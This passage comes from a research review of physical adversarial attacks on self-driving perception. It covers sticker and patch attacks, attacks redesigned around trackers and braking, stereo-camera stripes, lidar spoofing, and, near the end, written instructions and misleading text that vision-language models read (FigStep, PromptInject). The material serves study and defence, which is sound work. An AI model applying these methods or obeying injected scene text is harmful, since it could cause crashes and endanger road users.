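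Training Faster R-CNN only on plain square patches gave a score of 35.4 against patches, slightly worse than ordinary training, and less than 2 against either kind of clothing. This seems to contradict the success of rectangle training, but differences between the experiments may explain it. Li and colleagues placed their patches at random and limited each pixel change to a quarter of the range, while Wu and colleagues searched for the worst position and allowed changes of half the range on faces. Detecting people is also a different task from identifying faces.

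A detector's score against a flat patch isn't even a reliable guide to its score against other patches. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a Faster R-CNN trained on faint noise in the same way. It scored 93 and 94 against two attacks that use faint noise and 55 against a flat patch, but only 10 against a larger patch on a T-shirt.

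### Attacks redesigned for the defence

Many patch defences try to find the patch and cover or blur it before the picture reaches the model. Unlike certified masking defences, they come with no proof of robustness. An adaptive attack, redesigned with knowledge of the defence, can make the patch look less like what the defence searches for. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that simple attacks with full access easily broke most of the existing defences of this type.

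Newer defences have the same weakness. Li and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on ten defences that did not use their kind of adversarial training, each protecting an ordinary Faster R-CNN. Against adversarial clothing, none scored above 6. Against patches, the defences Jedi and SAC scored 64.4 and 57.1, both slightly better than training on faint noise, although Li and colleagues write that noise training beat all ten.

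*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that adaptive attacks easily got past SAC but had little effect on PAD, which relies on a large model that divides images into objects. The paper attributes PAD's resistance to its complexity, which makes it hard to calculate how the patch should change. This is weak evidence of robustness, because an effective patch may still exist even if it is hard to find. Attackers can often get around this difficulty by replacing the complex component with a simpler calculation while they design the patch. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car.

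An attack redesigned for one defence may defeat others. *SpaNN* (2025) reports that a patch designed to avoid its own detection method also evaded Jedi and another defence, Themis, more successfully than the adaptive attacks in those defences' original papers. But avoiding detection made the patch less effective at hiding people. A defence that misses most adaptive patches can therefore still be of some use, so an evaluator should count how often the model gives the wrong output as well as how often the defence finds the patch.

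Adversarial training has no separate patch finder for an attacker to evade. *RADAP* (2023) tested defences for face recognition and found that adversarial training with rectangles performed consistently under ordinary and adaptive attacks, while image compression and a filter that smooths sharp edges protected poorly against adaptive attacks.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their defence blurs areas with unusually strong contrast at any of several scales, then passes the picture to a detector trained on faint noise. Average precision was 88 against the flat patch, 62 against the T-shirt patch, and 70 and 55 against the two kinds of clothing. They argue that an attacker who keeps the contrast low enough to avoid blurring can make only small changes, which the training covers. But they prove the converse, that small pixel changes produce little contrast. A plain grey panel,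 for example, has no contrast inside it but may change the pixels a great deal. The defence's strength therefore has to be judged from the tests.

They tried three adaptive attacks with the flat patch. One used full knowledge of the defence to compute the patch, one added a penalty for contrast, and one restricted the patch to a narrow range of values.

| Version of the defence | Full knowledge | Contrast penalty | Narrow range |
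|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring, ordinary detector | 71.7 | 71.9 | 58.8 |
| Blurring, detector trained on faint noise | 90.0 | 88.0 | 92.7 |

The attack with the narrow range worked best on one version but worst on the combined defence, so an evaluator who reused it would have overrated that defence by almost five points.

### Attacks that nobody trained for

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) distinguishes robustness to several known attacks from "unforeseen robustness", meaning robustness to attacks the defender doesn't know about. It proposes updating a model with further adversarial training as new attacks appear. This suits a defender who can collect examples and retrain quickly, but it can't protect a car that encounters a new kind of sticker before the model has been retrained.

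Training on more varied patches can help a defence against patches it has not seen. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* retrained three patch-finding defences on 94 types of patch and tested them on two attack methods left out of the training. Against one of these, SAC's average precision rose from 4.2 to 71.3, while another defence, Ad-YOLO, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4. The attacks were new to the defences but not adaptive, so the results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who knows how the retrained versions work.

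The same paper reports that defences gain little against natural-looking patches. One reason is that such patches do less damage even without a defence. With the defence NAPGuard, average precision rose from 36.6 to 79.2 against an ordinary patch and from 71.2 to 74.0 against a natural-looking one. The first gain is about 15 times the second, but the final scores are close.

Average scores over many attacks can also overstate robustness. If a model is right on a share a of inputs under one attack and b under another, the share on which it withstands both is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. With 80% and 70%, this share is between 50% and 70%, below the average of 75%. The rectangle-trained face model scores 97% against a medium-sized patch and 0% against noise at 8/255. Its average is 49%, but an attacker who can use either attack can make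 it fail on every input by choosing the noise.

This difference is large in practice. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing, even where average scores had improved. This is possible because an attacker deliberately steers a model towards wrong answers.

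### What one test can say about another

Robustness to one kind of attack guarantees robustness to another only if the first set of attacks contains the second, or if a proof links them. Croce and Hein, for example, proved that certificates for L∞ and L1 (the sum of all the changes) together give a certificate for every norm in the same family. No such proof links faint noise to stickers. The experiments don't give a general rule either, because training on noise improved resistance to patches for some models and reduced it for others. If a defence has passed only a norm-bounded test, its resistance to stickers is therefore unknown.

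If a defence passes a patch test in which the attacker knew how it worked, it is reasonable to expect similar results against other shapes of about the same area, at least for classifiers trained on rectangles. The test doesn't justify that expectation for patches twice as large or for clothing that covers the whole body.

Li and colleagues argue that testing a realizable attack digitally is enough, because printing usually weakens the attack. But when Yuan and Zhang compared digitally pasted patches with photographs of real ones, the pasted patches were less successful than the real ones under most conditions. Defences can also behave differently on photographs. In the printed tests in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, several defences overtook PAD, which kept mistaking people for patches.

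## Tests on complete driving systems and cars on sale

If a car's detector misses a stop sign in one camera frame, it gets another frame a fraction of a second later. The detector's error causes a driving error only if the rest of the system fails to correct it in time.

Much of the correction comes from the tracker. It typically starts a record of an object, called a track, only after the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after the detector has missed it in R consecutive frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of three trackers. Baidu's Apollo driving software uses H = 4 and R = 6, the open-source system Autoware uses 3 and 5, and a tracker from a research paper uses 4 and 40. To make this last tracker delete an existing track, a sticker would have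 to hide the sign for 40 consecutive frames. At 20 frames a second that takes two seconds, during which a car at 35 mph covers 31 m.

Braking distance determines which frames matter. A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop. The table uses the two braking rates that Wang, Luo and colleagues consider.

| Speed | Hard braking (6.0 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) |
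|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

If a car doing 35 mph first recognises a stop sign at 15 m, it will cross the stop line even if it then recognises the sign in every frame. If the car is already tracking the sign at 40 m and starts to brake, a patch that works only at close range takes effect too late to help the attacker.

The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, can also override the camera model, for example when the car's satellite position shows that the road goes straight.

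### Five attacks that caused no missed stops

Most attacks on signs are hiding attacks, which make a system miss a real sign. Appearing attacks make it see a sign that isn't there. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published hiding attacks would make a complete driving system run a stop sign. They used five pairings of three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) with four detectors. RP2 is a later version of the method that Eykholt and colleagues used for their stickers.

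They printed full-size signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone along the path a car would take, from 45 m away to 4 m. They divided this path into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each range, using at least 400 frames per rate. They then drove a simulated car towards a simulated stop sign and randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at the rate measured for that distance. The tracker, the planner from Apollo and the speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, processed the remaining detections. They ran each attack ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph from varying starting positions.

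None of the five pairings caused a violation at any speed where the system reliably stopped for a clean sign. The table compares the share of frames in which the detector missed the attacked sign with the share in which it missed a clean one, averaged over the nine ranges.

| Attack | Detector | Attacked sign missed | Clean sign missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 points |
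| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 points |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 points |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15.0 points |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 points |

The paper reports the first column of percentages as the attack success rate, which makes the attacks look much stronger than they were. YOLOv2 never detected a clean sign more than 20 m away, so any frame from beyond that distance was almost certain to count as a success, even though YOLOv2 also missed the sign without the patch. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

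The attack's remaining successes were mostly at distances that did not affect braking. At 30 mph with hard braking, the car has to detect the sign by about 15 m away. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3 still detected the sign with the SIB patch in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker always had a track before the car reached the braking point.

The weak result for Faster R-CNN may be due to how the team reproduced the attacks. None came with source code, so the team rebuilt RP2 and FTE. For SIB, they printed images supplied by the attack's designers, who may have fitted them to a slightly different version of the detector. In the same set-up, the rebuilt RP2 had a 61.0% success rate, close to the original's rate of about 63.5%.

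Deleting detections at random also treats frames as independent, although real misses tend to come in runs. The simulation could be wrong in either direction, because runs of misses make an existing track easier to lose, while runs of detections help the tracker start one.

### The same car after a redesign of the attack

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance, with no change to the car. Attack designers usually use EOT to prepare a patch for many apparent sizes of the sign, giving each size equal weight. A car doesn't see the sizes equally often, because the sign's apparent width s grows slowly at first and quickly near the end. If a car approaches a sign of real width L at a constant speed v, and its camera has a focal length of f pixels and takes η frames a second, the number of frames per pixel of apparent width is

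ηLf ÷ (v s²)

A sign 20 pixels wide therefore appears in about four times as many frames as one 40 pixels wide. The redesigned attack samples signs of width s in proportion to 1/s². It also leaves out distances at which the car could no longer stop and those at which the detector can hardly detect a sign even without a patch. The patch then has to work in fewer views and can work better in each. In a separate simulation of RP2, designing the attack for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide gave almost no success between 5 and 20 m, while a range of 30 to 100 pixels gave success rates of 37% to 81%.

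The team printed the new patches and repeated the test. They counted only the six combinations of attack and speed in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. The original attacks had caused no violations in any of them.

| Redesigned attack | Attacked sign missed, before and after | Violations at 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 100% | not counted | not counted |
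| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 40% | 100% | not counted |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

Violations rose from zero to an average of about 70%, although the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, because the added misses were at the distances that decide whether the car stops. Changing only the weighting of sizes raised violations to an average of 20%, and changing only the range of distances raised them to 28%, so the attack needed both changes to reach 70%.

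Faster cars were easier to fool because they had to recognise the sign from farther away, where the patches worked better. The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph required an additional smoothness penalty because the first redesign rarely worked between 10 and 15 m.

The published attacks caused no violations in this car because they were not suitably designed, so a tester who used only those attacks could have wrongly concluded that the car was robust to stickers. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker designed it for the whole system, including the tracker and brakes.

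Even the original attacks worked in some settings. The team ran FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with the three trackers and both braking rates. With hard braking, FTE never caused a violation. With gentle braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker and 50% with Autoware's. The redesigned attack averaged 98% across all six settings. The comparison did not include a clean sign as a control. This matters because YOLOv5 detected clean signs in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m, about where a gently braking car would have to start slowing down.

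The original attacks failed completely against stop signs, but one aimed at pedestrians appeared to work. When the pedestrian wore a T-shirt with a published pattern designed to hide pedestrians, the simulated car hit them in 47% of runs on average. A redesigned pattern raised this to 82%. At 35 mph, the original pattern's collision rate ranged from 60% to 100%, depending on the detector. These tests also lacked a control with a plain T-shirt, but the results still suggest that complete driving systems do not always defeat the original attacks.

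### Planners and safety rules

Wong and colleagues attacked three agents from a public driving competition in the CARLA simulator, using patches designed either to stop the car or to steer it out of its lane. In two of the agents, NEAT and TCP, a network predicts a series of points for the car to follow, and an ordinary controller turns the points into steering and acceleration. If the points lead too far from the next satellite-navigation target, both agents steer towards the target instead.

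Patches that stopped the car often worked on several agents, while steering attacks had to be tailored to each. Some patches misled the network, but the controller or the navigation rule overruled it. Stopping attacks may have worked on more agents because a rule that catches large steering errors doesn't prevent needless stops. The attacker in these tests knew the network but not the rules. An attacker who also knew the rules could try to keep the car's deviation just under the limit, so the failed steering attacks don't show that the rules are a reliable defence.

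Other planners go directly from camera images to a planned path, so an attack has no separate sign detector or tracker to get past. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked several such planners on recorded drives. A single patch for all frames led to collisions in 13.6% of cases, compared with 38.4% when the attacker could digitally edit each image separately. One planner, GTRS-Dense, had collision rates of at most 3.7% under the patch attacks but did badly under the digital attacks. *Off the Rails* attributes the low rates to the difficulty of finding one patch that works in many scenes, not to general robustness.

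An attacker can make that task easier by choosing where the patch goes. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tests patches on a vehicle in front of the victim, both in simulation and with a small model car on two indoor tracks. A sign grows from a few pixels to hundreds as the car approaches, but a vehicle ahead can stay at about the same distance for minutes, so the patch has to work over a far smaller range of views.

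A patch can also affect steering directly through road markings. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work by Sato and colleagues in which a patch on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time. The same paper cites the zero violations for stop signs as a central reason for testing attacks on moving hardware. These studies show that the surrounding system protects some functions much better than others.

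### Early tests on single cars

The first attacks on commercial cars each covered one or two models. In March 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* reported that stickers on the road made a Tesla's Autopilot misjudge the lane and enter the oncoming lane. The lab also turned on the car's automatic wipers by showing an image on a television in front of the windscreen. Tesla replied that the lane result was not a real-world concern, because drivers can take over at any time and should be ready to. Tesla was defending the car and driver together and made no claim about the camera's robustness, so its argument would not apply to a car without a driver.

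Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) note in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that the sticker attack had not yet been demonstrated in real driving conditions. They attacked a production car's speed-sign reader on a test track in Israel, without access to its software. They used their own classifiers to generate about 1,500 altered speed limit signs, then displayed the signs on a television and photographed them from various angles. About 100 signs fooled a different classifier in over 90% of the views from which it read the unaltered sign correctly. The team picked a smaller set of these by hand, partly to cover a range of visibility, and printed them at full size.

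About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car at speeds between 30 and 70 km/h, and those that did nearly always fooled it on every lap. The printed signs had already passed heavy screening, and Morgulis and colleagues had expected fewer than 5% of unscreened signs to carry over to the car. An attacker could screen signs the same way, so the selection doesn't weaken the claim that the car could be fooled, but 40% is not the success rate of a typical pattern.

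The number of successes also depends on the attacker's goal. The team recorded a success if the car displayed the wrong speed limit they had chosen, or if the sign reader froze for about a minute, which some signs unexpectedly caused. They recorded a failure if the car showed no sign at all, although that is the goal of a hiding attack.

In 2020 the security company McAfee published tests on two Tesla models from 2016 with Mobileye camera systems. Four computed stickers made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers one at a time and found that a strip of black tape about 5 cm long, extending the middle bar of the 3, was enough. The cruise control accelerated the car toward 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. The car did this only when the driver first switched on cruise control with a double tap of the lever.

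The tape attack can be designed without machine learning, and a test that tried only computed patterns would miss it. McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and couldn't reproduce the error, though it describes that testing as very limited. Fortune (2020) reported that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016. The finding therefore applied to cars that were still on the road but no longer representative of new ones.

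### Four car models and thirty combinations

A test on one car can't show whether an attack works on cars in general. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test across car models, covering four from leading brands in the United States. It used the same three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had worked in earlier physical tests on detectors they weren't designed on. The researchers designed the patterns for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, using two open detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

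The team drove past each printed sign at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, three times per set-up. They counted an attack as successful if the car didn't correctly show the sign on its display. The tests therefore measure whether the car recognised the sign, not whether it would have braked.

Of the 30 combinations tested, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers' tests on research models. This average doesn't give the risk to an individual owner, because an attack worked every time on the vulnerable cars and never on most others. Three runs per combination are too few to rule out occasional exceptions.

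The two successes are important because the attackers used published patterns and had no access to the cars' software. The 28 failures are less informative because nobody had redesigned the patterns for these cars, and the stop-sign simulations showed that a redesign can make a large difference. The FTE attack's original paper had reported success against a commercial car, but the new tests found that this success did not carry over to commercial systems in general.

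The team kept the cars' identities secret and informed the companies. They published a list of five models, one of which they did not test. This protects owners, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results on the same cars or finding out whether a manufacturer has fixed the problem.

### Cars that remember signs

While investigating the low success rate, Wang, Xie and colleagues found an unexpected feature in three of the cars, which they call spatial memorization. Once such a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it no longer needs to react to the sign, for instance because it has passed that location. When the team showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it, the car still had the sign stored 60 seconds later.

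If a tracker deletes an object after 6 or 40 missed frames, a hiding attack can still succeed after the car has detected the sign. The car may detect the sign at 45 m, but the tracker deletes it if the patch then hides it for enough frames. In a car with spatial memory, one detection that lasts long enough to be stored defeats the hiding attack for the rest of the approach. The same memory helps an appearing attack, because the car has to detect the false sign only once.

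To calculate the effect, let t be the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. At speed v the car covers a distance vt in that time. An approach of length d therefore contains

m = d ÷ (vt)

segments, each of which gives the car one opportunity to store the sign. If hᵢ is the success rate of a hiding attack in segment i, and aᵢ that of an appearing attack, then the success rates for the whole approach are

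hiding: h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

Suppose an approach has five segments, and each attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each one. The hiding attack must succeed in all five, so it works in 0.5⁵ of approaches, or about 3%. The appearing attack needs to succeed in only one, so it works in 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A test that counts single frames would score both attacks at 50%.

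The average can also mislead when success rates differ between segments. If an attack never works in the first of two segments and always works in the second, its average is again 50%, but it always fails as a hiding attack and always succeeds as an appearing attack. With the same rates in each segment, hiding can never be easier than appearing, because hiding's overall success rate is the product of the segment rates, which can't exceed the lowest of them, while appearing needs only one success, and the chance of that can't be less than the highest.

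The team applied the hiding formula to published attacks, using their success rates on research detectors to which the attacker had full access. The average success rates of three attacks fell from 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%, respectively. These figures were calculated, not measured on cars, but they show that memory alone could explain most of the gap between the original papers and the commercial tests. The formula also changes which research looks useful. One improvement to an attack raised the usual score by more than 20% but raised the calculated success over a whole approach by only 1%.

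### What the formula assumes about speed and chance

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the segments are independent, which is as unlikely for segments as it is for single frames.

Suppose the patch works in 80% of segments in half of all approaches, where conditions suit it, and in 20% of segments in the other half. The average is still 50%. The table shows what happens over five segments.

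| How the segments are related | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 97% |
| Good and bad approaches (80% and 20%) | 16% | 84% |
| All five succeed or fail together | 50% | 50% |

Correlation makes hiding attacks succeed more often than the formula predicts, and appearing attacks less often. The calculated 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2% therefore probably underestimate the risk. The size of the error is limited, because a hiding attack's overall success rate can't exceed its rate in the segment where it works least often.

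The stop-sign measurements by Wang, Luo and colleagues show how much the independence assumption can matter. Each of their distance ranges can be treated as one segment. The redesigned RP2 patch succeeded in 36.1% of frames in the nearest range, 65.8% in the next, 88.0% in the third and 100% beyond that. If the ranges are independent, the patch succeeds in all of them 20.9% of the time. The true rate could be higher, but it can't exceed the 36.1% measured in the nearest range. The original FTE patches never hid the sign between 5 and 15 m, so their rate is zero whether or not the ranges are independent. Correlation between ranges matters most for attacks that work moderately well at every distance.

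Direct evidence on how errors cluster in driving systems is scarce. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested patches in CARLA on three driving systems built around models that process images and text. Failures lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames. Runs this long can occur even when frames are independent. If an attack succeeds in each frame with probability p, the average run is 1 ÷ (1 − p) frames, or about 6.2 frames at a success rate of 84%. Run lengths are evidence of correlation only if they are longer than the success rate per frame would predict, so a test should report both run lengths and that rate.

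The formula's result also depends on the car's speed. Suppose a car can first recognise a sign at 45 m and needs one second to memorise it. The approach contains about 20 one-second segments at 5 mph and about 3 at 35 mph. A patch that hides the sign in 90% of segments would succeed in 12% of approaches at 5 mph and 73% at 35 mph, if the segments were independent and the patch worked equally well at both speeds.

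The commercial tests took place at 5 mph, which gives the car the most opportunities to see the sign and lets it stop within half a metre, so even a very late detection is useful. At 35 mph, a car that recognises the sign at 10 m can display it correctly and still fail to stop in time. In the RP2 example, a car at 25 mph needs to recognise the sign from at least 10 m away, and counting only those distances raises the attack's success rate from 20.9% to 88.0%. The low success rate on cars on sale is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary driving than about driving at 5 mph. A test at normal speed could find many more successful hiding attacks.

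### False signs on cars on sale

Appearing attacks have done much better on commercial cars, as the formula would predict. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design patterns that resemble logos or graffiti but that cars detect as stop or speed limit signs. An attacker can put the pattern on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle without touching a real sign.

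They tested the patterns on the sign readers of two production cars from leading brands, again without access to the software. They drove past ten times per scenario and cleared the car's memory between runs so that a false sign stored during one pass could not count as a success in the next. The attack succeeded 97% of the time across two types of sign and several positions.

This is much higher than the 6.67% for hiding attacks, but the difference doesn't only reflect the strength of the patterns, because the attacks had opposite goals and memory favours appearing attacks. An appearing attack that worked in half of the segments would already have a 97% success rate over five segments, so the result doesn't imply that the pattern fools the car in nearly every frame. On research models, the average success rate was 83.3% under varied distances, angles and light.

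Tests of appearing attacks, unlike tests of hiding attacks, must also check whether people take the pattern for a real sign. If they do, the car has made no error. In a user study, 68% of participants took the patterns from an earlier method, NDD, for real traffic signs. Ma and colleagues therefore penalised recognisable features such as the word "STOP" in their own design.

In a driving simulator, their patterns caused unnecessary emergency stops in every run, while patterns from earlier methods caused none. The tests on production cars measured only whether the cars recognized the sign, so they don't show whether a car on sale would brake for one. Two of the researchers, Ningfei Wang and Alfred Chen, also worked on the stop-sign simulations and the test of four car models. No independent group has yet repeated the commercial results on the same cars.

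## Physical attacks outside the printed-patch model

Most of the attacks described so far use printed patterns computed by an optimiser. Researchers who assume that every attacker works this way can miss easier attacks. Anyone can print plain stripes, for example, but an optimiser run against one detector may never produce them. A study limited to printed patches also leaves out attacks that use lamps, lasers, scratched lenses or ordinary writing.

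### Stripes in front of a stereo camera

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and uses the difference between their images to estimate distance. Software finds the same point in both images and measures the sideways shift d between them, in pixels. If the lenses are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, the distance to the point is

Z = fB ÷ d

This works only if the software matches the right points. On a surface with regular stripes, several matches fit about equally well because the stripes look alike, and a wrong match gives a wrong distance. The table shows the effect of a two-pixel error for lenses 12 cm apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

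| True distance | Correct shift | Estimate if the shift is 2 pixels too large | Estimate if it is 2 pixels too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 24 pixels | 4.6 m | 5.5 m |
| 10 m | 12 pixels | 8.6 m | 12 m |
| 20 m | 6 pixels | 15 m | 30 m |

The same small error matters far more at long range, and it moves an object farther away by more than it brings one closer.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns, without any machine learning, to control how far away real obstacles appeared to stereo cameras. They trace the weakness to the cameras' pixel sampling and calibration, both of which can affect how the software matches the two images. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or up to 12 m closer. These figures are maximums, so they don't show how often the attack works or how much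 it typically changes an obstacle's apparent distance.

The team also tested a second commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports the same weakness across the sensors, algorithms and AI models. The stripes exploit the matching problem that all stereo systems must solve, whereas a pattern computed for one network often fails on another.

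In a driving test, a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. Half a second of projection was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. At 20 frames a second, that is 10 frames, more than enough for the Apollo and Autoware trackers to start tracking an object. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. A car at that speed travels 5.6 m in half a second.

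A brief error is enough to cause a needless stop, as with false signs. Making an obstacle look farther away is potentially more dangerous because the car may brake too late, but the attacker would probably have to sustain the illusion longer. The half-second result doesn't apply to that attack.

Earlier work, such as *DepthVanish* (2025), attacked stereo depth with computed patches. As defences, *DepthVanish* recommends combining stereo with other ways of measuring depth, such as lidar, and training on similar attacks. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that leading defences did not stop their patterns. They propose using the similarity scores of the candidate matches to detect and suppress false depths. This method targets the ambiguity between matches, so it doesn't depend on having seen a particular pattern in training.

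Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the same errors can happen without an attacker, for instance in front of a striped fence. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix the problem even if they consider attacks unlikely. Ordinary safety tests could also find it if they include enough regular patterns.

### Light, scratches and lasers

An attacker can also interfere with the light that reaches the sensor. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack that points two strong light sources at a stereo camera. One light appears brighter through the left lens and the other through the right, so the software mistakes them for a single nearby obstacle. The attack leaves no altered object to find afterwards, and patch certificates don't cover it.

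Damage to the camera can have a similar effect. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers filmed a scene with an Intel RealSense stereo camera, first with clean glass covers over both lenses and then with a scratched cover over one. With clean covers, the camera measured the marked area at close to its true distance. With one scratched cover, the same area appeared as a solid false surface much closer to the camera. The clean covers are a good control because they rule out the glass itself as the cause.

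The second lens did not help here because a stereo camera needs both images to calculate a distance, so spoiling either can spoil the result. A second lens did help in the projector test by Biton and colleagues, where one good view could be enough to find the object. The value of a second camera as a defence therefore depends on whether the system uses it as a backup or needs it for every measurement.

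The attacker has to reach the camera to scratch its cover, which is harder than leaving something at the roadside. But a scratch looks like ordinary wear and stays on the camera wherever the vehicle goes. Two countermeasures tested in the same paper left roughly 30% to 45% of the error in daytime scenes.

The sensor also determines which materials an attacker can use. A thermal camera records heat, so a pattern of coloured inks that all emit heat equally well is invisible to it, while a warm or cold patch may stand out. Testing with printed colours therefore gives almost no evidence of a thermal camera's robustness.

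Newer lidar hardware has changed which robustness claims hold, so some results from older sensors may no longer apply. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses, so an attacker with a laser can add false points to the scene or make real ones disappear. Earlier studies had concentrated on one sensor, the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024) tested nine lidars from the first and newer generations. Some newer models vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it much harder to place a convincing false object because the attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire. The paper also describes a way to remove real objects that doesn't need this prediction and can work on newer sensors.

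### Writing that a model can read

Traffic-sign classifiers choose from a fixed list of signs, so they can't interpret other text. Many newer driving and robotics systems use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can read writing in a scene. An attacker can therefore target these systems by writing a false statement or an instruction in the scene.

A sign with English text avoids nearly all the difficulties of a printed patch. Large black letters on white need no special ink, and sign makers have long chosen lettering that people can read from a distance, at an angle and in poor light. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model, since any model that reads English can read the sign. A defence that looks for strange textures won't detect the sign, because it has none.

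A misleading sign works because the model reads it correctly and then relies on it too much, whereas a patch makes the model detect something that isn't there. Even perfect perception would therefore not prevent the sign attack. The model also can't ignore all text, because a car has to follow a real "road closed" sign.

People have used readable text against cameras before. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes clothes by the designer Kate Rose, covered in what look like number plates and meant to make automatic plate readers record false plates. One design spells out part of the US Constitution in the style of old Californian plates. Designing the clothes only requires making the text look like a plate.

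*RedPhys* is the broadest comparison of text attacks with other attacks on vision-language models. It tested 12 attack methods on 13 models, using 832 cases that each paired a picture with a question about driving, robotics or another physical task. An AI system chose a plausible wrong answer for each case, and the text attacks based their messages on that answer. The published success rate counts every wrong answer, but the models answered 32.9% of the questions wrongly without any attack, so the last column subtracts that share.

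| Method | What the attacker changes | Wrong answers | Above no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysPatch | pixels in limited areas of the picture | 33.0% | 0.1 points |
| ImageMix | blends in a second picture, with no optimisation | 44.8% | 11.9 points |
| FigStep | adds an image of misleading text | 49.4% | 16.5 points |
| Chain-of-Attack | faint noise over the whole picture | 54.6% | 21.7 points |
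| PromptInject | adds instructions to the written question | 64.8% | 31.9 points |

The localised patch had almost no effect, while the image of plain text raised the error rate by half. Among the pixel-altering methods in the table, only noise over the whole picture beat the text image, and nobody could apply that noise to a real street. The patch's 33.0% "success rate" consists mostly of errors the models would have made without it, so it does not mean that the patch fooled them a third of the time.

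These figures don't measure how dangerous a real sign would be. FigStep supplies its text as an extra image rather than as part of the scene, where the words would be smaller, slanted and surrounded by other things. PromptInject changes the user's question, which a person at the roadside cannot do. Both methods also use a wrong answer chosen for each picture and question. The maker of a fixed sign must guess the question, though for a car it is fairly predictable.

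The patch result is also limited because the attacks were designed on other models and had one try each, without being tested on the victim model first. An attacker who can buy the product and experiment on it may do better. The comparison does show that text needs much less preparation than a patch to have an effect under the same restrictions.

Larger models were not consistently better at resisting text attacks. FigStep raised the error rate of the smallest of the three Qwen3.5 models by 15.9 points and that of the largest by 22.1 points. The largest model answered more questions correctly without an attack, so it had more correct answers to lose. The tests were run with explicit reasoning switched off, and many of the models were small or fast versions, so stronger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

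Filters designed for visual attacks did little against the text image. Two barely changed the attack's success rate, and with a third, BlueSuffix, the rate rose slightly from 49.1% to 50.8%. When instructions were added to the question instead, BlueSuffix cut wrong answers from 65.6% to 43.9% because it cleans the written input, but it had no comparable way to clean words inside an image.

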